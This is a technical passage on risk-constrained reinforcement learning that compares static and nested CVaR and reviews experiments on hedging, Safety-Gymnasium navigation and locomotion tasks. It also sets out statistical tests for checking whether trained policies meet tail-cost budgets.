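At B in the two-stage example, the action left has cost 4 with probability 0.1 and cost 1 otherwise, so its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 4. With K = 0 and the best ν, the average score is log N + 4/N. This is 2.432 at N = 3, 2.386 at N = 4 and 2.409 at N = 5, so the score is lowest when N equals the CVaR.

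The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Run complete episodes with the current policy.
2. For each transition, compute x = c + N(s′), taking N(s′) from a copy of the critic that changes only occasionally. This keeps the targets stable.
3. Train two networks to lower the average score. One predicts ν(s), and the other predicts the gap between VaR and CVaR, which cannot be negative. Their sum is N(s).
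4. Run new episodes and give each action a penalty of (x − ν(s))⁺/α. At α = 0.1 and ν(s) = 20, the penalty is 30 if x = 23 and 0 if x = 18.
5. Make actions with higher penalties less likely.

Coache and colleagues prove that large enough networks can represent the nested values to any accuracy, but this doesn't guarantee that training will find such networks. Errors in the values at later steps also carry back to earlier ones. An error of 0.1 in the same direction at each of 252 steps would add up to about 25 at the first step.

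### Static and nested agents on the same task

*Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (Zhang and Godin, 2026) compares static and nested CVaR in a financial task with 252 daily steps. The agent sells an option on a basket of four US bank stocks for about $12. If the basket is worth more than $100, roughly its starting value, after a year, the agent must pay the buyer the difference. To limit its losses, the agent chooses each day how many shares of each stock to hold and pays a 0.1% fee on trades. A model fitted to ten years of market data generates the prices.

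At each of four tail levels (0.075, 0.05, 0.025 and 0.01), Zhang and Godin trained one static agent with the threshold formula and six nested agents with different scoring functions. They tested each agent on 10,000 simulated years, then on options with only 2 to 10 months left. The table shows results in dollars for agents trained at α = 0.05. The last four columns give the static CVaR of the final loss at that level.

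| Agent | Mean profit, 12 months | 12 months | 10 months | 6 months | 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.22 | 4.16 | 4.16 | 4.35 | 4.63 |
| Nested, logarithmic score | −1.11 | 4.89 | 4.34 | 3.64 | 3.58 |
| Nested, rational score | −1.12 | 5.32 | 4.78 | 3.93 | 3.66 |

Over the full year, the static agent had the lower tail loss and the higher mean profit. Over periods of 6 months or less, all six nested agents trained at this level had lower tail losses than the static agent. Zhang and Godin explain that the static agent holds more stock, so the average rise in share prices builds a buffer against losses at the end. That buffer has less time to grow over a shorter period, which probably explains why the ranking changes.

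The short tests measure static CVaR from a new start partway through the year, so they do not directly test either objective. The full-year comparison may also understate how well a static agent can perform, because the state that Zhang and Godin define leaves out the cash account. Without it, the agent has no direct record of past gains and losses, which the best static policy may need.

At α = 0.01, four of the six nested agents had a lower full-year CVaR than the static agent's 9.42. But the static agent trained at α = 0.05 had a CVaR of only 5.26 when measured at α = 0.01. The nested agents' lower CVaR is therefore due to the static agent training poorly on few tail samples at α = 0.01, not to an advantage of nested CVaR.

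The nested values are very high. For the agent with the logarithmic score at α = 0.05, the critic estimated 137, and a separate nested simulation gave 150. Both figures exclude the income from selling the option. The static agent's CVaR on the same basis was about 16. With the rational score, the critic estimated 108 but the simulation gave 154, so the choice of scoring function can lead the critic to underestimate the risk substantially.

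These agents also seem to be far from the nested optimum. The seller could simply buy 1.001 baskets at the start and hold them all year. The shares would always cover the payment to the buyer, even after the trading fee, so the loss could never exceed the purchase price with interest and fees, about $102. Nested CVaR cannot exceed the worst possible loss, so this plan's nested CVaR is at most about $102 at any α. Either the estimates near $150 are much too high, or the trained agents do worse on their own objective than this plan.

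Training also tended to diverge when Zhang and Godin left out any of three measures. They used separate critic networks for each day, trained them in blocks starting with the last block, and subtracted a constant from each block's targets. They subtracted the constants because the scoring functions give weak training signals at large values. This is safe because subtracting a constant from every outcome lowers CVaR by the same amount.

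### When the limit causes the inconsistency

Nested CVaR ranks plans consistently over time, but a plan that meets a nested limit at the start can exceed the same limit later. Suppose α = 0.1 and the budget is 25. The next state has a nested value of 40 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. The bad state makes up half of the worst 10%, so the nested CVaR at the start is 20, which is within the budget. If the episode reaches the bad state, the nested CVaR from there is 40, which exceeds the budget.

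This problem can arise without CVaR. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) illustrates it with an example from Haviv (1996), where both the objective and the limit are ordinary averages. A person wins a lottery with probability 0.1, then chooses whether to squander or save money. The chance of bankruptcy must be at most 0.3.

| Result | Choice | Satisfaction | Chance of bankruptcy |
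|---|---|---|---|
| Win | squander | 50 | 1 |
| Win | save | 30 | 0.05 |
| Lose | squander | 20 | 0.4 |
| Lose | save | 10 | 0.2 |

Judged from the start, the best plan is to squander after a win and save after a loss. It gives an average satisfaction of 14 and a 0.28 chance of bankruptcy, which is within the limit of 0.3. After a win, however, the plan leads to certain bankruptcy, so it fails the limit if the limit is applied again at that point.

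Osogami and Morimura prove that a constrained plan stays optimal if two conditions hold. First, if one plan will never be better than another at the next step and will sometimes be worse, the objective must not rate the two as equally good at the start. Second, once the constraint is met, it must stay met while the agent follows the same policy. A limit on the worst possible cost of the whole episode meets the second condition, because new information can rule out bad outcomes but cannot add any. Limits on the mean, variance or CVaR generally do not meet it.

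They fix this by imposing the limit in every state the policy can reach. In the lottery example, the person must then save in both cases, which lowers average satisfaction from 14 to 12 and the overall chance of bankruptcy to 0.185. Anyone who checks the plan later will find it within the limit.

Chow and Pavone instead carry a changing limit through the episode:

new limit = old limit + risk in the new state − risk in the old state

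Here "risk" means the nested risk of the remaining costs under the best plan. In the lottery example, the limit becomes 0.3 + 1 − 0.28 = 1.02 after a win and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.28 = 0.22 after a loss. The original plan meets both. (Chow and Pavone give saving in both cases as the solution, with a satisfaction of 12, but their equations allow the better plan.) This remedy keeps the agent to its original plan, but it does not protect someone who has just won, because a probability is always below 1.02.

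The changing limit is also hard to compute because its formula requires the risk of the best plan, which the algorithm has yet to find. *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) uses dynamic programming to find that plan. At each step, the algorithm chooses an action and a limit for every possible next state. The state must therefore include the current limit, which makes a nested constraint more complex than a nested objective.

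This difficulty remains with a fixed multiplier on nested risk, because the correct weight on risk in a later state can depend on how the episode reached that state. The weight is the multiplier times all the adversary's weights along the way.

### Choose by who judges the risk and when

Static CVaR is the right limit if a regulator counts finished episodes. The regulator cares how many episodes go over budget and by how much, and nested CVaR doesn't measure either.

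The agent can still replan under a static objective if it keeps the original threshold and counts past costs. In the traveller example, the threshold is 65 minutes. At B′ in busy traffic, 10 minutes have passed, so 55 remain. The expected excess over those 55 minutes is 31 minutes for the direct road and 60 for crossing to B, so the traveller keeps to the plan and takes the direct road.

Nested CVaR is the right choice when an operator may stop and replan at any step and will judge only what can still happen. The limit needs to apply in every reachable state, because a plan that meets it at the start could be over it when the operator checks later.

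An operator who reviews a 1,000-step episode at a few points doesn't need nested CVaR at every step. If the reviews happen at the start and at three later points, the designer can divide the episode into four stretches and apply CVaR once to each, working back from the end. The agent must then track the cost accumulated since the last review. At α = 0.1, keeping the resulting value within budget guarantees that at least 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of episodes stay within budget. With nesting at all 1,000 steps, the guaranteed share is practically zero.

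## Test which guarantee the trained policy meets

A trained policy can exceed its limit because the critic is wrong, training averaged over states, discounting gave late costs too little weight, or the policy's actions don't depend on the cost already incurred. Complete test episodes can separate these causes. The tester freezes the policy, draws new start states, and records the cost of every step and the critic's prediction at the first step.

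### Four comparisons

An invented example shows how far apart the numbers can be. Let α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, and let the budget be 25 over 1,000 steps, or about 2.5 after discounting if costs are spread evenly. Every episode from one tenth of the start states has a cost of 1 at each of steps 200 to 299, and episodes from the other start states have zero cost. The critic's predictions are 20% too low.

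| Quantity | Value | Multiple of its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Critic: average of the start states' CVaRs | 0.68 | 0.3 |
| Critic: CVaR of the pooled start states | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| Measured CVaR of discounted cost | 8.5 | 3.4 |
| Measured CVaR of undiscounted cost | 100 | 4.0 |

A method that compares the first number with its limit will stop penalising cost, even though the cost in the worst tenth of episodes is four times the budget.

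The first comparison is between the measured discounted CVaR (8.5 here) and the critic's pooled prediction (6.8). Both estimate the same quantity, so a gap larger than sampling noise is critic error. The test episodes need to use the same kind of actions as the critic's training targets. Otherwise, a critic trained on randomly varying actions will appear wrong when the test uses the policy's average action.

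Cost critics tend to underestimate cost. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested two mean-cost methods, CPO and PID Lagrangian. They compared the critics' predictions with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy, and found that the predictions were consistently too low during training. The policy is trained to choose actions with a low predicted cost, so it tends to choose ones that the critic underestimates. Suppose two actions both cost 10, and each prediction is independently 2 too high or 2 too low with equal probability. The lower of the two predictions is 8 with probability 3/4 and 12 with probability 1/4, so it averages 9, which is below the true cost. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports severe underestimation and poor constraint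 satisfaction in SAC-Lagrangian, which is SAC with a multiplier on mean cost. Both papers checked predictions of mean cost. Checking CVaR takes more episodes, because only a fraction α of them are in the tail.

The next comparison uses only the critic. If the critic's pooled CVaR is over the limit but the average of its per-state CVaRs is under it, averaging can explain why training accepted the policy. If the critic failed the first comparison, the tester can measure the gap between pooled and averaged CVaR directly by running many episodes from each of several fixed start states. If training updates the multiplier from another number, such as an average over replayed states, the table should include that number too.

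The same test episodes give both the discounted and undiscounted values, which can be compared by dividing each by its own limit. In the example, the discounted value is 3.4 times its limit and the undiscounted value is 4.0 times its limit, so discounting accounts for only a small part of the problem. If only the undiscounted value were above its limit, discounting would explain the whole failure.

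The last comparison keeps the environment's state fixed and changes the cost accumulated so far, for example from 5 to 30. A policy that doesn't receive the accumulated cost as an input can't respond to this change, so inspecting its inputs is enough to rule out a response. If the policy does receive it, taking the same action at both costs suggests that it hasn't learned to use this input, although in some states the best action is the same for both.

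Even when the action changes, it can change in the wrong direction. If the simulator can restore a saved state, the tester can force each of two actions from that state and let the policy finish the episode many times. For each action, the tester then computes the CVaR of the remaining cost and the average excess of total cost over the threshold ν. At B in the two-stage example, right has the lower CVaR but left has the lower average excess, so a policy that picks right when both actions earn the same reward is following per-state CVaR.

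### What a number of episodes can certify

The percentile guarantee is the easier one to test. If an episode exceeds the budget with probability p, then n independent episodes all stay within it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.1 and n = 29, this is 4.7%. So if 29 episodes all stay within the budget, p is below 10% with 95% confidence. Showing that p is below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 such episodes.

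A test can also allow some episodes to exceed the budget if the tester decides beforehand how many episodes to run. For the 10% limit, it can allow one such episode in 46, two in 61 or four in 100. Policies that meet the limit will often fail these tests. One that exceeds the budget in 5% of episodes passes the 29-episode test only 23% of the time and the 100-episode test 44% of the time.

The developer must also choose the policy before the test. Suppose a developer runs the 29-episode test on 20 saved versions of a policy, each with a true exceedance probability of 10%. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 62%. Testing the selected version on new episodes avoids this problem.

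Certifying CVaR requires the largest possible episode cost, M. An event that happens once in 1,000 episodes is unlikely to appear in a test of 100, but if it costs 100,000, it alone contributes 1,000 to CVaR at α = 0.1. Let b be the highest cost in the test, and let p be the 95% upper limit on the probability of a cost above b. The threshold formula with ν = b then gives

CVaR ≤ b + p(M − b)/α

In the 1,000-step running tasks, M is 1,000. After 100 episodes without any cost, p is about 3% and the bound on CVaR is 295, almost twelve times the budget of 25. Bringing the bound down to 25 takes 1,197 episodes if all are cost-free, and almost 5,900 if the highest cost seen is 20.

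Published tests usually report an estimate of CVaR without such a bound. With 100 episodes and α = 0.1, the estimate is the average of the ten highest episode costs. The 90/10 policy has a true CVaR of 100, but a test of 100 episodes often contains fewer than ten episodes that cost 100. The estimate averages about 88, and one test in five gives 70 or less. Sample CVaR tends to be too low, so an estimate slightly under the limit is weak evidence of safety.

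### Standard methods on three navigation tasks

Tetteh and Fleming applied one such test to five standard methods that limit mean cost, using simulated robot tasks from Safety-Gymnasium with a cost budget of 25. In the navigation tasks, a robot has to reach goals or press buttons among hazards. They ran each final policy for 100 episodes with new layouts, always using the policy's average action, and averaged the results over one to four training runs.

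| Method | Task | Return | Mean cost | CVaR at α = 0.1 | Multiple of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
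| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointButton1 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

(TRPO and FOCOPS are on-policy methods that, like CPO, keep each new policy close to the last.)

Only CPO's policies fit the title of the paper, *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*. In the other eight rows, the mean cost is also over budget, so those methods missed the limit they were meant to enforce. These results show that the policies are unsafe, but not whether a CVaR limit would have worked better.

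The paper's clearest case of a safe mean with an unsafe tail is in another task, PointPush1, where one method had a mean cost of 20 and a CVaR of 204. Allowing for rounding, that is the highest CVaR possible with this mean, so nearly all the cost came from the worst tenth of episodes.

Discounting may contribute to the failures. The critics learned from discounted costs, which give late steps little weight, but the highest-cost navigation episodes accumulated cost over much of their length.

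### Stronger constraints did not repair the tail

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four families of stronger constraints in 38 runs, 29 on PointGoal1 and 9 on PointButton1, with one run per setting:

- Feasibility gating (13 runs) uses a critic that predicts whether a violation lies ahead. In one version, the policy seeks reward only in states that the critic considers safe.
- Budget as state (4 runs) gives the policy the unspent fraction of the budget and replaces the reward with a penalty once the budget is gone.
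- A tail-driven multiplier (12 runs) keeps an ordinary mean-cost critic but raises the multiplier according to the tail of the last ten training episodes.
- A per-state quantile-CVaR critic (9 runs) penalises the CVaR of cost-to-go in each state, while the multiplier follows the CVaR of measured episodes, as in SL-SAC.

All four failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost grew, return fell towards zero, but CVaR stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, where only the last two families ran, return was near zero at every setting and CVaR stayed between 200 and 420.

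The penalty grew without improving the tail, as the late-choice process predicts for per-state CVaR. But the tail-driven multiplier also failed, and its critic predicts mean cost, which doesn't have per-state CVaR's inconsistency. The budget-as-state runs failed too, although their policies received the cost accumulated so far. Per-state CVaR therefore cannot be the only cause of the failures, and these runs don't show whether it was a cause at all.

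Two other features of the design could have hurt the results. At α = 0.1, the CVaR of ten episodes is just the cost of the worst one, so a multiplier that follows it is following a very noisy signal. Also, a quarter of each training batch for the quantile critic came from the 10% of stored steps with the highest costs. If 10% of steps are costly, this raises their share of the batch to 32.5%. Unless the loss corrects for this, the critic will overestimate the risk of actions with uncertain outcomes, which could help explain why return collapsed.

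### Safe tails in the running tasks

Tetteh and Fleming found that the tail of the cost distribution was safe in the running tasks, which they call locomotion. They tested their own version of WCSAC and OQ-SAC, which adapts ORAC and combines optimistic exploration with a penalty on per-state CVaR. The table gives mean return, then CVaR at α = 0.1, averaged over three runs, or five for OQ-SAC on Walker2d.

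| Task | OQ-SAC | WCSAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 / 0 | 2,756 / 0 | 3,255 / 597 | 3,146 / 581 |
| Ant | 2,656 / 0.9 | −683 / 4.5 | 2,909 / 6.1 | 171 / 15 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 / 10.7 | 481 / 34.3 | 1,273 / 6.8 | 551 / 54 |
| Hopper | 877 / 1.0 | 1,016 / 180 | 1,164 / 97 | 517 / 18 |

OQ-SAC kept tail cost within budget in every run on three tasks and in four of five runs on Walker2d. WCSAC did so only on HalfCheetah and Ant, and its return on Ant was negative. SAC-Lagrangian, which limits only mean cost, did so on Ant and Walker2d.

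Neither OQ-SAC nor this version of WCSAC adjusts its multiplier. WCSAC used a weight of 5 throughout, and OQ-SAC used 20 to 30, chosen separately for each task. OQ-SAC's training never compares cost with the limit of 25, so its safe tails come from a well-chosen penalty rather than an enforced constraint. Because the weights differ, OQ-SAC's advantage over WCSAC may not come from a better estimate of CVaR.

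A more controlled comparison replaced OQ-SAC's CVaR penalty with a penalty on mean cost and kept the weight and the exploration method the same. The tail cost was within budget in every run on both tasks tested. On Hopper, the mean-cost variant had a return of 1,246 and a CVaR of 0.5, against 877 and 1.0 for the full OQ-SAC. The CVaR penalty was unnecessary for a safe tail on these tasks. But when almost every episode has zero cost, limits on the mean and on any version of CVaR are all easy to meet, so the comparison can't show which penalty is better on harder tasks.

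Lower mean-cost targets also helped. In one run each, SAC-Lagrangian reached a CVaR of 0 on HalfCheetah with a target of 10 and on Hopper with a target of 5. Only a mean cost of 2.5 or less, a tenth of the budget of 25, would guarantee a CVaR within the budget.

No method kept the CVaR of episode cost within budget on any of four navigation tasks, where CVaR ranged from 76 to 475 and return never exceeded 8. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a method can control the tail when the policy reliably produces episodes that are both safe and rewarding. OQ-SAC stayed within budget in all of 200 test episodes on HalfCheetah, but in only 7% on PointButton1. Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that the type of task could also explain the results, since every success was in locomotion and every failure in navigation.

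They also varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, with one OQ-SAC run per setting:

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | CVaR at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 41 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 177 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397 |

In the first two rows, the sample percentile is within the budget, since at most 10% of episodes exceed it, but the CVaR is 1.6 and 4.6 times the budget. Neither sample certifies the percentile guarantee, because a test of 100 episodes allows only four to exceed the budget.

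### Methods trained to limit CVaR

McCarthy and colleagues measured the tail of episode cost for policies trained with WCSAC and with their own method, ORAC, on modified versions of PointGoal1 and PointButton1. Episodes lasted 400 steps and the budget was 10. They trained each method ten times at α = 0.5 and ten times at α = 0.25, and tested each policy for 100 episodes. The table gives mean reward, followed by CVaR at the α used in training.

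| Method and level | PointGoal1 | PointButton1 |
|---|---|---|
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 33.8 / 8.7 | 14.2 / 11.9 |
| ORAC, α = 0.5 | 34.2 / 8.9 | 13.9 / 9.6 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.25 | 32.1 / 10.6 | 10.1 / 11.4 |
| ORAC, α = 0.25 | 32.8 / 10.0 | 11.2 / 12.7 |

Four of the eight averages are within the budget, and the largest excess is 27%. SAC-Lagrangian did much worse, with a CVaR at α = 0.5 of 25.4 on PointGoal1 and 29.4 on PointButton1, though its mean costs of 15.5 and 19.7 were also over budget. ORAC's average of 10.0 has a standard deviation of 2.9 between runs, so some of the policies in that average must have been over budget.

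These tails are far closer to the budget than those Tetteh and Fleming found, although both budgets allow one unit of cost per 40 steps. But McCarthy and colleagues measured CVaR over the worst quarter of episodes (α = 0.25) rather than the worst tenth (α = 0.1), and a CVaR of 10 at α = 0.25 allows a CVaR of up to 25 at α = 0.1, which is 2.5 times the budget. They also trained for five million steps instead of one million and changed the simulation to speed up learning. Their results suggest that some control of the tail is possible in navigation, but don't show that it extends to the worst tenth of episodes.

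In CityLearn, a simulation of a building's energy use with random power cuts, WCSAC and ORAC both met a CVaR limit of 720 at α = 0.05. Their CVaRs were 700 and 703, compared with 861 for SAC-Lagrangian. WCSAC and ORAC had mean costs of 623 and 630, so their CVaRs were only about 12% above the mean, and a somewhat lower limit on mean cost might have worked as well.

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* reports mean costs from 30 test episodes per run. Because SL-SAC's tail level is 0.5, a mean of 12.5 or less implies a CVaR within the budget of 25. Seven of the ten tasks meet this condition on average across runs. At a tail level of 0.1, the mean would have to be 2.5 or less, which only three tasks meet.

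### Experiments that try to isolate the risk measure

Trained policies often fail to meet their stated limit, but most of these experiments cannot show whether the cause is the choice of risk measure, critic error, the multiplier or the difficulty of the task. A few comparisons come closer to separating these causes.

McCarthy and colleagues tested WCSAC with two ways of calculating CVaR, using α = 0.5 and five runs for each. The original version averages the critic's upper quantiles, while the other uses the threshold formula with a learned threshold, following Kim and colleagues. With a budget of 10, the threshold version lowered the measured CVaR from 14.3 to 9.0 on PointGoal1 and from 25.8 to 13.0 on PointButton1. Mean cost also fell, by 36% and 51% respectively, with a small loss of reward. McCarthy and colleagues attribute the improvement to easier optimisation, but the policy may also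 be more cautious because using one threshold in many states overstates the risk in most of them. As printed, the threshold formula applies the threshold to cost-to-go without adding the cost already incurred, so the experiment compares two per-state penalties and does not test static CVaR.

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* varies SL-SAC's tail level from 1, where CVaR equals mean cost, down to 0.2. Lower levels reduced average cost during training, and returns stayed competitive. But the level affects both the policy's penalty and the multiplier, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

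*Beyond CVaR* compares static and per-state CVaR most directly. Its agents all learn quantiles of return in a similar way. Two, QR-SRM and QR-CVaR, optimise static CVaR and receive information about past rewards. A third, QR-iCVaR, chooses actions by per-state CVaR. The tasks are trading an asset whose price tends to return to its average, and landing a spacecraft in wind. The table shows the CVaR of discounted return at the level used in training. Higher CVaR is better.

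| Task and level | QR-SRM (static) | QR-CVaR (static) | QR-iCVaR (per-state) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading, α = 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Trading, α = 0.2 | −0.21 | −0.27 | −0.17 |
| Landing, α = 0.5 | 4.1 | −6.3 | −1.3 |
| Landing, α = 0.2 | −13.5 | −19.1 | −18.8 |

Static CVaR has a clear advantage only in the first row. The per-state agent did best in the second. In the landing task, its results had standard deviations of about 30 between runs, far larger than the differences in the table.

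A control in the same experiment gives another reason for caution. At α = 1, QR-SRM has the same objective as QR-DQN, the ordinary version that maximises mean return. In the landing task, however, QR-SRM trained at α = 1 had a CVaR of −8 at α = 0.2, while QR-DQN had −25. The choice of risk measure cannot explain this gap, which is larger than any in the table. Both static agents trained for CVaR at α = 0.2 also had a worse tail than the QR-SRM agent trained on the mean. *Beyond CVaR* attributes such results partly to blindness to success, the problem that Greenberg and colleagues found in their maze.

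None of the agents in *Beyond CVaR* has a separate cost limit, so the experiment doesn't test how the risk measure interacts with a changing multiplier. The comparisons by Lim and Malik and by Zhou and colleagues don't test this either.

An experiment that isolates the risk measure would give every policy and critic the spent cost, use the same distributional critic, and update every multiplier from measured episode costs. It would vary only the policy's penalty, using mean cost, per-state CVaR or expected excess over a threshold. Each task should have a known policy that meets the limit, to rule out failures caused by an impossible limit. The late-choice process would be a good first task, because simple arithmetic shows which policy is best and that the per-state rule does not select it.
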